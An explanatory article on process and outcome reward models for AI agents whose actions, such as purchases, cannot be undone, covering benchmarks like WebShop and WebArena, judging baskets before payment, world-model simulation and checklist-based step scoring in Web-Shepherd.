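# Process and outcome reward models for tasks with irreversible actions

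## Step rewards, outcome rewards and actions that cannot be undone

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of another model. Developers use reward models to train large language models and to pick the best of a deployed model's possible next actions. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a finished attempt, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step, even if the attempt is unfinished. Much of the early work on the distinction concerned mathematics problems, where fixing a wrong line takes only the time needed to write another.

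An AI agent is a language model that acts through a web browser or other software, so it can place orders, send messages and delete files. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of human judgements on the individual steps such agents take. Its premise is that someone solving a mathematics problem can often repair an error, while an agent that has sent a mistaken email or deleted an essential file often cannot.

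### An agent that buys a lamp

An agent is told to buy a dimmable brass desk lamp for less than 40 dollars. It types a query into a shop's search box, opens one of the results, selects the brass finish and clicks "buy now". Each of these is an action. After each action the website returns a page, and what the agent receives of that page is its observation. In *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025), which presents a PRM for web browsing, an observation consists of a text outline of the page's elements and a screenshot, and the actions are browser commands such as click, scroll and type.

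The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. It includes facts that no page displays, such as whether the seller has the lamp in stock, so researchers describe web tasks as partially observable. In practice, they use the history in place of the state. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) treats the state at a given step as the instruction plus every observation and action up to that point.

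The policy is the model that chooses the next action. A language model chooses by sampling from probabilities, so it may pick different lamps from the same results page. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, from the first page to the order confirmation. A rollout is one run of the policy from a given state, not necessarily the first, to the end of the task. A researcher can put the agent back on the results page ten times, let it finish each time, and count how many runs end with the right lamp.

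### What each kind of model takes in and learns from

An ORM takes the instruction and a whole trajectory as input and outputs one score, usually an estimate of the probability that the attempt succeeded. Its training label is the result, 1 if the agent ordered a lamp that fits the instruction and 0 if it did not. These labels take very little effort to produce when a program can check the result.

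A PRM takes the instruction, the history so far and an action, and scores that action. Training it requires a label for every step, and these labels are harder to get than outcome labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sources of step labels into human annotation, automatic methods and mixtures of the two. Human labels are more faithful, but automatic methods can produce far more of them.

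Fan and colleagues had human annotators give each step one of three labels. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Opening the page of a promising lamp would earn +1. Following a valid link to a page that fails to load would earn 0, because the agent could not have known it would fail. Selecting the black finish would earn −1. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. Clicking "buy now" with the black finish selected would therefore earn −1, although the same click would be right with brass selected. Pairs of annotators working independently from written rules agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps.

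The distinction between the two terms is less clear in the literature than these definitions suggest. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the classic ORM as having an output at every token (a word or piece of a word), with the final result copied onto all of them as the training label. Such a model can produce a score halfway through an attempt, but its training labels never single out a bad step within a successful attempt, because every token of that attempt is labeled 1. The textbook therefore distinguishes the two types by their training labels. A model that learns from a separate label for each step is a PRM, even when those labels come from running rollouts and counting successes.

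### Value and advantage

Correctness is an awkward thing to ask of a click. Xi and colleagues point out that an agent which opens the wrong page can press the back button and carry on, so the click was poor without being an error in the sense that a false line in a proof is an error. They prefer to score an action by how likely it makes eventual success. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a standard name for this quantity: value. The value of an action is the final reward that the policy earns on average if it takes the action and then carries on in its usual way:

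Q(s, a) = E[ r | s, a ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward at the end of the attempt, and E stands for the average over rollouts. The value of a state, V(s), is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take there, weighted by how often it takes them. The advantage of an action is how far it beats that average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the results page shows two lamps, and the policy opens the first in 60% of runs and the second in 40%. Opening the first leads to a correct purchase 30% of the time, and opening the second 80%. The value of the results page is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, so opening the first lamp has an advantage of −0.2 and opening the second +0.3. These values depend on the policy as well as the lamps. If the first lamp does badly only because the agent tends to forget the finish on that seller's page, opening it would have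 a higher value under a more careful policy.

### Two uses of a score

In training, a learning algorithm uses the scores as rewards and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which steps caused the success or failure. If the agent finds an ideal lamp, selects black and buys it, an ORM gives the whole trajectory a low score, which penalises the good search along with the bad selection. In the labels that Fan and colleagues collected across four sources of tasks, between 25.5% and 64.3% of the steps in failed trajectories were correct, and between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful ones were wrong.

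At inference, when the trained agent is working on a real request, it uses the reward model to choose among candidates. The simplest method is best-of-n, in which the policy samples n candidates and the agent uses the one with the highest score. A candidate can be a whole trajectory or a single action. With single actions, the policy might propose five clicks for the current page, the PRM scores all five, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one. Xi and colleagues also use beam search, which extends each of several partial trajectories with several possible actions and keeps only the best few. Beam search requires the agent to keep several unfinished attempts open, and comparing whole trajectories requires it to finish several and discard all but one. Kim and colleagues note that finishing several attempts does not work when booking a non-refundable air ticket.

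A single mistaken score can also do more harm at inference than during training. In training it is one of many thousands of scores, and it does lasting harm mainly if the reward model keeps making the same mistake. At inference, a single false acceptance, where the reward model lets a wrong action through, can be enough to spend the customer's money.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Whether that money is lost depends on the action. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) propose four classes of actions, adapted from work on long-running database transactions. The paper is about users who change their minds while an agent is working, but the classes also apply to an agent's mistakes, since in both cases the agent has already done something that does not fit what the user wants.

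| Class | What it takes to undo the action | Shopping example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action left the world as it was | Scrolling a page |
| Reversible | An inverse action that restores the earlier situation exactly | Adding a lamp to the cart |
| Compensable | A further action that leads to an acceptable situation, at a cost | Ordering a lamp that the seller will take back |
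| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Buying a non-refundable ticket |

Zhai and colleagues apply the first label, "idempotent", only to actions that leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. This is slightly misleading, because in computing the word usually means that an action has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, which includes actions that do change something, such as setting a switch to "on".

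They also separate the world from the agent's own record of events. A developer can always delete the last ten steps from an agent's context and let it continue, but the order it placed is still on its way. For actions in the world, the overhead of changing plans rises from class to class. It is zero for an idempotent action, usually small for a reversible one, and always above zero for a compensable one, whatever algorithm the agent runs. After an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, the agent can no longer satisfy that instruction in full. The proof is short because these results follow almost directly from the definitions. It is better read as a careful statement of the problem than as a discovery about agents.

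An action's class depends on its terms. Zhai and colleagues class a booked ticket that the customer can cancel for a fee as compensable, and a settled payment as irreversible. Clicking the same "buy now" button can therefore fall into either class, depending on the seller's returns policy, and an order may change from compensable to irreversible when the return period ends. The button may not show which class applies, so an agent has to work it out. For a shopping agent's developer, the important boundary is between the second class and the third, because every mistake beyond it causes some loss. In the broad sense, "irreversible action" covers both compensable and irreversible actions.

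Xi and colleagues stress that an agent can undo a bad click, while Fan and colleagues stress that it often cannot undo a bad tool call. These claims are compatible because they concern different steps, and one shopping trip contains both kinds. In Zhai and colleagues' test scenarios, which have 12 to 15 steps, the first compensable action comes at step 9, after the searching and drafting. The lamp purchase likewise has a series of harmless steps before a consequential one.

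### The test environments

Researchers rarely let experimental agents loose with a real credit card. The closest thing to the lamp example is WebShop, a simulated shop that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled with about 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 instructions written by crowdworkers. It has four types of page: search, results, item and item detail. The agent can either enter a query or choose a button, and choosing "Buy" ends the attempt. Only then does it receive a reward, between 0 and 1:

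r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + price within limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The price term is 1 or 0, and the factor r_type is low when the product is obviously a different kind from the one requested. The lamp instruction has one attribute (dimmable), one option (brass) and a price limit, so a dimmable black desk lamp at 35 dollars scores (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. WebShop results include the average reward and the success rate, which counts only attempts with a reward of exactly 1. The difference matters for purchases because a customer who receives the black lamp has the wrong lamp, even though the attempt earned 0.67. Human experts in the original study earned a reward of 1 on only 59.6% of instructions.

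*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of tasks. It provides working replicas of four kinds of website (a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing a shop's content), along with tools such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia. The 812 tasks range from looking up an old order to deleting reviews. For tasks that change something, a program inspects the site afterwards, for example to check that an order exists, so the agent may take any route that achieves the goal. Scripts then return the sites to a fixed starting point. This makes the environment convenient for experiments, but unlike in a real shop, a mistaken purchase has no lasting consequences.

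Some of the original tasks are faulty or impossible, and human testers completed only 78% of the original set. This led to WebArena-lite, a subset of 165 tasks that first appeared in *VisualAgentBench* (2024). *WebATLAS* (2025) describes the subset as a higher-quality test than the full set, and Kim and colleagues used it for their PRM. Each task accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the success rate, so small differences between agents mean little.

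*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a simulated household into a text game in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands to open a drawer, heat a potato or put a pan on a table. It has six types of task, with 3,553 tasks for training, 140 for testing in familiar rooms and 134 for testing in rooms the agent has never seen. When an action fails, the game replies "Nothing happens", and the agent can try something else. The game leaves out tasks that involve slicing, which is about the only action in this kind of kitchen that an agent could not undo.

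## Why finished attempts cannot simply be compared

In mathematics, a language model can write several solutions to a problem and an ORM can pick one. This best-of-n selection over whole trajectories wastes only the computing time spent on the rejected solutions. Kim and colleagues base their argument for a PRM in web browsing on the difference between this case and the web. If an agent makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable plane ticket, the customer may own eight tickets before the ORM can compare the attempts. They conclude that ORMs are unsuitable for inference-time search on the web and that the agent must choose between single actions.

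The ticket example appeared earlier in *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same university with several of the same authors. That paper gave repeated purchases of a non-refundable ticket as a typical error of web agents. It had agents predict the result of each action before taking it, which suggests that step scores are not the only way to prevent such errors.

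### Eight purchases in numbers

Suppose each attempt to buy the brass lamp has an independent 0.6 probability of success and otherwise buys a wrong lamp. One attempt then buys 0.4 wrong lamps on average. Eight attempts have a 1 − 0.4⁸ ≈ 99.9% chance of buying at least one right lamp, but on average they also buy 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 wrong lamps, and 4.8 right ones for a customer who wanted one. Even a perfect ORM can't change these numbers, because it scores the attempts only after all eight payments have been made.

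Now suppose the agent stops each attempt at the last page before payment. A judge examines the basket and the steps that led to it, and accepts 90% of correct baskets and 20% of incorrect ones. The agent discards rejected baskets and pays for the first one the judge accepts.

P(accepted) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

P(wrong, given accepted) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 0.129

The agent prepares 1 / 0.62, or about 1.6, baskets for each purchase, and 12.9% of its purchases are wrong.

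| Method | Items bought | Wrong items on average | Chance of getting a right item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no judge | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Eight finished attempts, then an ORM | 8 | 3.2 | 99.9% |
| Baskets judged before payment | 1 | 0.13 | 87.1% |

Preparing more baskets does not raise the 87.1%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same problem in programming, where a model writes programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and these false acceptances limit accuracy no matter how many programs the model writes. Only a stricter judge or a better policy raises that limit.

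Assuming independence also makes the result look better than it is. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the problems that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a false acceptance is more likely. Suppose half of the shopping agent's instructions are easy, with 90% of baskets right, and half are hard, with 30% right. The average is still 60%, but with the same judge the agent now gets 2.4% of the easy purchases wrong and 34.1% of the hard ones, or 18.3% overall. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model with a high penalty for errors, it could be zero, meaning that the user was better off without the model.

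### Timing, unit and prediction

The judge in this example scores a whole path and predicts whether the purchase will be right, so it resembles an ORM more than a PRM. It still keeps the customer from ending up with eight lamps, because it scores the paths before the agent pays. Irreversible actions require judgement before execution, and scoring every step is only one way to provide it. The ticket argument combines three questions that a developer can answer separately: when the judgement comes, what unit the judge scores, and what the score predicts.

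The label "process reward model" does not indicate whether a model can score an unfinished attempt. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a process reward model for software repair agents that scores only completed trajectories. It rates the whole attempt on several criteria and adds up the weighted ratings. It can therefore prefer one failed repair to another because the agent got closer to the faulty code. This is useful information, but for a shopping agent it would arrive after the payment. *Divergent Paths* (2026) presents Precog-RM, which instead reads an unfinished trajectory and predicts a single final outcome. A developer could consult a model like this before the agent pays.

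| Judge | When it judges | What it scores | What the score predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' PRM | Before the action | A single action | Progress through a checklist |
| *SWE-TRACE* | After the attempt | The whole trajectory | The quality of the agent's work |
| *Divergent Paths* | During the attempt | The trajectory so far | The final outcome |
| The basket judge | Before payment | The path up to payment | Whether the purchase will be right |

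A step score can also come too late to prevent a mistake. If a model scores the log the next morning and gives the click on "buy now" a −1, it has identified the exact step that went wrong, but the order has already shipped.

Kim and colleagues' claim about ORMs is therefore too broad. It holds for a live shop in which every attempt runs through to payment, but not for their own test on WebArena-lite, where the sites can be reset and an ORM could choose among finished attempts.

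### Where single steps still need scores

Judging one basket works because the lamp purchase has only one irreversible action, at the end. A trip may require separate payments for a non-refundable flight, a hotel and a concert ticket. A judge can approve the whole plan in advance, but the hotel may sell out after the agent has paid for the flight, so the agent needs a new judgement before each payment. Errors also accumulate across payments. If the policy and judge from the example handle three independent payments, all three purchases are right in 0.871³, or about 66%, of trips, compared with 0.6³, or about 22%, without the judge.

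An early error can put the goal out of reach before the agent has prepared a shopping basket to judge. The agent might spend a single-use voucher on the wrong product, or delete the only email that gives the customer's measurements. Every basket it prepares afterwards may be wrong. A good judge will reject them all, which prevents a bad purchase but still leaves the customer without the right product. To avoid this, the judge needed to assess the action before the agent spent the voucher or deleted the email.

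In other tasks the agent cannot prepare alternatives side by side. It can place a particular bid in an auction or send a particular message to a seller only once, because the same situation will not recur. A shopping basket is easier, since the agent can empty it and fill it again, but a seat that an airline holds for ten minutes may be gone by the time the agent has looked at two others. When the agent cannot prepare alternatives, it can still compare possible next actions, but it can compare whole attempts only by imagining how they would go.

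Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* that choosing action by action ties the agent to its current plan. If the agent has started on a difficult route, picking the best next click keeps it there, even when an easier route was available from the start. This is a reason to compare whole attempts wherever the environment allows it.

### Copies of the environment

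The most direct way to make finished attempts comparable is to give each one its own copy of the environment. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent ten times per task, each time on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) that started from the same saved state. A language model compared the screenshots before and after each action and wrote down what had changed. A second model read the ten accounts together and chose one attempt.

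They tested this on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work on a Linux desktop. With GPT-5 as the policy, a single attempt succeeded on 62.6% of tasks and the chosen attempt on 69.9%. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, the figures were 49.8% and 60.2%. An earlier GPT-5 agent that chose among candidates at every step reached 63.4%, although the two agents also differ in other ways. In 159 tasks, the ten GPT-5 attempts included both successes and failures. According to the benchmark's scripts, the judge chose a successful attempt in 78.4% of these. The researchers checked its apparent mistakes by hand, found that the scripts had rejected some valid solutions, and revised the figure to 92.8%.

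Judging the attempts together worked better than rating them separately. When another judge rated each GPT-5 Mini attempt on its own from 1 to 5 and the agent kept the highest-rated one, the success rate was 50.4%, hardly better than with a single attempt. A developer who can hold several prepared baskets at once may therefore do better by having a judge compare them than by having each one rated separately. One GPT-5 attempt cost 72 cents on average, so ten cost about seven dollars before any judging.

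Copying a computer does not copy the online services it uses, such as a shop. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that attempts on separate machines can still interfere with one another through email, cloud storage or a shopping cart, because all the machines share the same account. Following common practice, they also left out eight OSWorld tasks that need a Google Drive login, which are the kind of task in which an action has effects outside the machine.

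Systems researchers have started to build state copying into the software that agents run on. In *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), several branches start from one frozen state, and each keeps its file changes in a separate layer. When a branch succeeds, for instance by passing its tests, the system applies its changes to the original in one operation and cancels the other branches. The system therefore accepts the first success without comparing it with other finished attempts. Best-of-n would have to hold back every branch's changes until all the branches had finished.

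Deciding how much to copy is difficult. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent connected to a database. Copying the agent's files and memory but not the database makes the branch inconsistent, while copying everything takes too many resources, so the system has to identify what the session depends on. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving, restoring and branching an agent's surroundings, isolates local files and processes, but isolating remote data requires the remote service to support branches too. A retailer could arrange that for an agent working on its own order system, but a customer's agent has to use the retailer's system as it is.

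### Draft orders

An agent can often postpone an irreversible action. Zhai and colleagues argue that only changing the tools can reduce the losses from compensable and irreversible actions. Developers can add ways to reverse an action, make actions reversible by default, or schedule irreversible steps last.

A draft order follows the last piece of advice. The agent records the seller, product, finish, total price and returns policy, and stops before paying. It can discard a draft without committing the customer to anything, so it can prepare several, perhaps from different shops, and let a judge compare them as if they were finished attempts. The eight-ticket objection therefore does not apply to drafts.

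Drafting an order first works only if the site lets the agent prepare an order without placing it, which one-click purchasing does not. A draft can also go out of date. The judge may approve a lamp at 38 dollars that costs 43 by the time the agent returns to pay, so the agent has to compare the final page with the draft before it clicks. Some drafting steps have effects of their own, such as reserving the last seat on a flight, so developers need to check that the steps are reversible.

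### Simulating the result of an action

If the agent can neither copy the environment nor stop at a draft, it can try to predict how the environment would respond to an action, using a world model. For web agents, this is usually a language model that reads the current page and a proposed click, then describes the page that would follow. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes two uses of world models at inference. As a simulator, the model generates possible futures, which the agent uses to select an action. As a verifier, it screens or rewrites an action the agent has already proposed.

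Chae and colleagues first tested whether ordinary language models could already predict the result of an action. Given a page and an action, the models had to pick the true next page from two options. Four leading models of the time averaged 54.75%, where guessing gives 50%. Seeing the results did help GPT-4o choose actions, however. It picked the correct action out of ten candidates 53% of the time from the current page alone, and 73% when it also saw where each action led.

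One approach trains a small world model on about 14,000 recorded steps from WebArena. The model describes only what changes on the page, since most of a page stays the same after a click. At each step, the policy proposes several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and a value model scores the predictions. With GPT-4o as the policy, this selection raised the success rate on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6%.

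Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, developed a similar system, WebDreamer, and tested it on live websites. GPT-4o predicts the result of each candidate action, then rates it as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The system averages several ratings for each action and carries out the one with the highest average. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, success rose from 26% to 37%.

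Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with tree search, which explores by actually clicking and goes back when a path looks unpromising. On VisualWebArena, a resettable benchmark, tree search succeeded on 26.2% of tasks, WebDreamer on 23.6% and an agent with no search on 17.6%. But tree search took 786 seconds per shopping task, compared with 179 for WebDreamer. Going back also meant resetting the site and repeating the earlier actions, so they could not run tree search on live sites.

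Both systems score each action, so they are a form of step scoring. The simulation gives the scorer a predicted result as well as the proposed click, which seems to help. When Chae and colleagues removed the predicted page on a sample of 200 tasks, the success rate fell from 22% to 18%. Gu and colleagues found that scoring actions without simulation brought only a small part of WebDreamer's gain.

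Later systems extend this idea. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes two of them. WebEvolver develops the world model and the policy together, and R-WoM looks up outside knowledge to counter invented or outdated predictions. The paper's own system also uses the world model's knowledge when proposing plans. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), the agent tries out sequences of software commands in a world model, revises them based on the simulated responses and then selects one plan to carry out. This makes it possible to compare whole attempts again, using simulated attempts instead of real ones.

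Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on purchases in *From Word to World*. They trained world models on WebShop trajectories to predict both the next page and whether the task had succeeded. Before checking out, the agent simulates the checkout, buys only if the model predicts success, and otherwise keeps shopping. Like the basket judge, the model in effect predicts the outcome before execution. The table gives the success rates for four of their seven agents, by the maximum number of simulated checkouts.

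| Agent | None | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents improved, but the two strongest gained at most four points, and most agents did worse with 50 checks than with some smaller number. Li and colleagues attribute this decline to repeated checks changing the history the agent reads, which pushes its behaviour away from what the world model saw in training. False acceptances would also make results worse as checks increase, because each extra check gives a wrong basket another chance to pass.

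### How simulation errors limit the method

Online shops are unusually hard to simulate. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) explains that every WebShop query can return a different set of products, so the world model has to invent a catalogue and keep it consistent. Chae and colleagues examined 50 wrong predictions by hand, and in 42% of them the model had described things that could not be there, such as products the shop did not sell. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, their method raised success on shopping tasks only from 18.8% to 19.3%, compared with a rise from 9.4% to 13.5% over all WebArena tasks.

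Errors also build up over several steps. WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. At two or three steps, the simulator proposed clicks on buttons that were not on its predicted page. Every path then seemed to lead towards the goal, and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

Li and colleagues measured this drift by letting agents complete tasks inside the world model and replaying the same actions in the real environment. The replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions the agents had chosen in the real environment in ALFWorld, the household game, and 67% as often in WebShop. These averages are for one of their two world models, whose predictions exactly matched the next observation 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld and 79% in WebShop.

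Starting the simulation from real search results was an effective remedy, raising GPT-4o's WebShop figure from 56% to nearly 100%. An agent can search and read in the real environment and simulate only the step it cannot undo.

*Memphis* (2026) takes a related precaution in a test environment where GPT-6.1 Sol plays shops, workers and a client. The model works from a file of facts and records of real conversations, and is instructed not to add shops, items or prices. Such instructions can discourage the model from making things up, but they do not supply facts missing from the file.

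Even an accurate simulator is of little use to an agent that ignores it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact clone of the environment to experiment in, which removed prediction error, for four kinds of game and robot task. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the clone than without it. Across these tasks and a set of visual questions, some agents called the simulator less than 1% of the time, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Requiring agents to simulate did not reliably help. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a fixed rule connected the prediction to the purchase, so the agent had less room to misread it.

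### Checking against the real site

An agent can also look for evidence in the real environment without changing it. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces BlackSwan, a procedure that holds back every state-changing action. The language model first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways it could be wrong. It tests each possibility against the history or with new read-only actions, such as opening a page. If any is confirmed, the action is blocked and the agent drafts another.

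In their example, an agent splits a dinner bill. It confirms the amount and the guest list but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. A check that covers only whether the amount and the list are right would approve the payment. For the lamp, the agent might usefully suspect that the basket contains the black version, which it can test by opening the basket.

On WebShop, BlackSwan raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%. Li and colleagues' agents mostly gained less from simulated checkouts, but the two studies used different language models, so their results do not show which method is better. Oh and colleagues also tested BlackSwan on the harder tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of nine simulated everyday apps. BlackSwan completed 81.6% of these tasks when the model fixed its list of suspicions before looking for evidence, and 72.7% when it formed them while looking. With three of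 the four language models they tried, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many AppWorld tasks as an agent without checks, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost.

BlackSwan lets an action go ahead if the agent cannot resolve a suspicion about it without carrying it out. This rule suits reversible actions better than purchases. For example, it would let the agent buy a lamp whose page does not say whether it is dimmable, although a cautious buyer would ask the seller or choose another lamp. InferAct, an earlier method, instead estimates whether the agent's behaviour fits the user's instruction and can hand a doubtful purchase to a person.

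Checking proposed actions is also a poor way to notice missing ones. Omitted changes were the most common error for every agent that Oh and colleagues tested on AppWorld, and BlackSwan still left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks. The last chance to catch omissions is the action that ends the task, when the agent can compare everything it has done with the instruction. BlackSwan rejected that action in 20.7% of the tasks that eventually failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded.

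## Scoring actions against a checklist of subgoals

An agent that compares possible next actions needs a score for each, and one source of scores is a record of what a competent person did in the same situation. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Web-Shepherd, the PRM they justified with the plane-ticket argument, on such records. The model scores a proposed action by how far the action takes the agent through a list of subgoals.

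### Learning from expert actions

Annotators received three hours of training and wrote instructions for tasks on 50 real websites, such as booking a reservation or finding a product's warranty period. They then carried out the instructions while a tool recorded each page and action. Project managers discarded about 15% of the material. The dataset has 851 instructions (244 easy, 426 medium and 181 hard), and the median recording has about 5 steps for an easy instruction and 20 for a hard one.

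The recordings contain only correct actions. To obtain wrong ones, the researchers had several language models propose actions for the same pages and kept proposals that differed from the expert's. Some different actions are just as good, such as clicking on a search box before typing in it, so the researchers used rules to remove the obvious cases, though they acknowledge that the rules miss some. The final dataset has 9,473 expert actions and 30,960 rejected ones. They describe this as about 40,000 "step-level preference pairs", but that number seems to count single actions. Matching each rejected action with the expert's gives about 31,000 pairs.

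GPT-4o then wrote a checklist for each instruction from the expert's recording. The checklists are deliberately coarse. For example, if the expert applied two filters, the checklist has one subgoal for filtering, so an agent can apply them in either order. Most checklists have three to five subgoals.

Each action comes with written feedback and a label of "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" for every subgoal. In one example, the instruction asks for a laptop's warranty period, and the subgoals are to search for the laptop, open its page and find the warranty. Typing the laptop's name into the search box gets "Yes" for the first subgoal and "No" for the other two. A rejected click gets "No" for all three.

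This method needs no rollouts, but it treats the expert's action as the best one. Web-Shepherd's training pages also come from the experts' recordings, so few of them are pages that an agent reaches by mistake, such as a checkout page with the black lamp in the basket. The researchers note that appropriate scores are hard to assign once an early error has taken the agent off the intended path.

### From labels to a score

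Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist of subgoals for each new instruction. For each proposed action, it then reads the checklist, the page, the history and the agent's stated reason for the action. It writes a short assessment and labels each subgoal.

Counting the "Yes" labels would produce many ties. A language model also calculates a probability for each word it might write next, so the researchers use the probabilities of the labels instead:

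r(o, a) = (1 / (K × L)) × Σ [ P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress) ]

Here o is the observation, a is the proposed action, L is the number of subgoals, and K is the number of assessments the model writes (five in the benchmark tests). The sum covers every subgoal in every assessment.

Suppose the agent has opened the page of a suitable lamp, and black is the default finish. With a single assessment, clicking "brass" might receive these (invented) probabilities:

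| Subgoal | P(Yes) | P(In Progress) | Subgoal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for desk lamps | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Open a dimmable lamp under 40 dollars | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Select the brass finish | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Place the order | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The action's score is (0.97 + 0.93 + 0.90 + 0.08) / 4 = 0.72.

The agent could also click "buy now" with black still selected. The scores for searching and opening the page stay the same, and the score for selecting brass falls to 0.10. But the click places an order, so the last subgoal might score 0.85. The average is 0.71, only 0.01 below the average for the right action. If the last subgoal scored 0.90, the agent would buy the black lamp.

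A good model should recognise that this order is for the wrong lamp and answer "No" to the last subgoal, but the formula doesn't enforce this. Because the score is an average, completing one subgoal can make up for skipping another. Averaging does little harm while the agent can still go back, but it is a poor rule for scoring payments.

Most of the 0.72 is credit for searching that the agent has already done, and the same click would get a different score from a checklist with six subgoals, so the 0.72 is also not a 72% chance of success. A developer can use the score to rank the actions available on one page, but has no obvious threshold above which paying is safe.

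### WebRewardBench

Web-Shepherd introduces WebRewardBench, a benchmark for testing step scores without running an agent. It contains 776 steps from 220 tasks. Of these, 707 come from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded human browsing on real websites, and 69 from WebArena. At each step, the PRM scores one preferred action and four rejected ones.

The benchmark has three metrics. Mean reciprocal rank gives each step a score of 1 if the preferred action is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, then averages over all steps. Random ordering would score about 46 out of 100. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the preferred action is ranked first, and random guessing would score 20%. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the preferred action is ranked first at every step.

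The table gives the results on the WebArena set when every model received a reference checklist and the text of the page.

| Model | Mean reciprocal rank | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.2 | 37.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.0 | 39.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 53.6% | 15.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 91.1 | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 97.8 | 95.7% | 85.0% |

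The labels 3B and 8B give the models' sizes in billions of parameters. Judging by the percentages, this set has only 20 tasks, so 85.0% is 17 tasks and 15.0% is three. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but with so few tasks, the 8B model's true accuracy could be from about 62% to 97%. On the three larger Mind2Web sets, its trajectory accuracy was between 51.3% and 61.2%, compared with 5.1% to 11.6% for GPT-4o.

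A deployed agent has no reference checklist. When the 8B model wrote its own checklists, its trajectory accuracy was still 80.0% on the WebArena set but fell to between 38.5% and 50.0% on the Mind2Web sets.

The benchmark's tasks are also short, at about 3.5 steps on average. If the 8B model kept its 95.7% step accuracy over 20 steps and its errors were independent, it would rank every step correctly in only 42% of tasks. The benchmark also counts all errors equally, even though ranking the wrong purchase first might cost the customer 40 dollars and ranking the wrong search query first might only delay the agent by a few seconds.

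### What the checklist, feedback and data contribute

Checklists helped even models with no special training. On the WebArena set, a reference checklist raised GPT-4o-mini's mean reciprocal rank from 34.4 to 60.0 and GPT-4o's from 59.2 to 69.7, although GPT-4o's trajectory accuracy stayed at 15.0%. Two versions of the 3B model, one trained without checklists and the other without written feedback, did substantially worse than the full model.

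Using label probabilities also made a large difference. The 8B model's average trajectory accuracy across the four test sets was 14.8% when it wrote one assessment and the researchers scored its labels directly. Using the probabilities of the labels raised this to 48.2%, and averaging over five assessments raised it to 63.7%.

To test the effect of data size, the researchers trained the 3B model on part of the instructions. The table gives its trajectory accuracy.

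| Test set | 25% of instructions | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 11.3% | 21.5% | 33.6% | 48.6% |
| WebArena | 10.0% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% |

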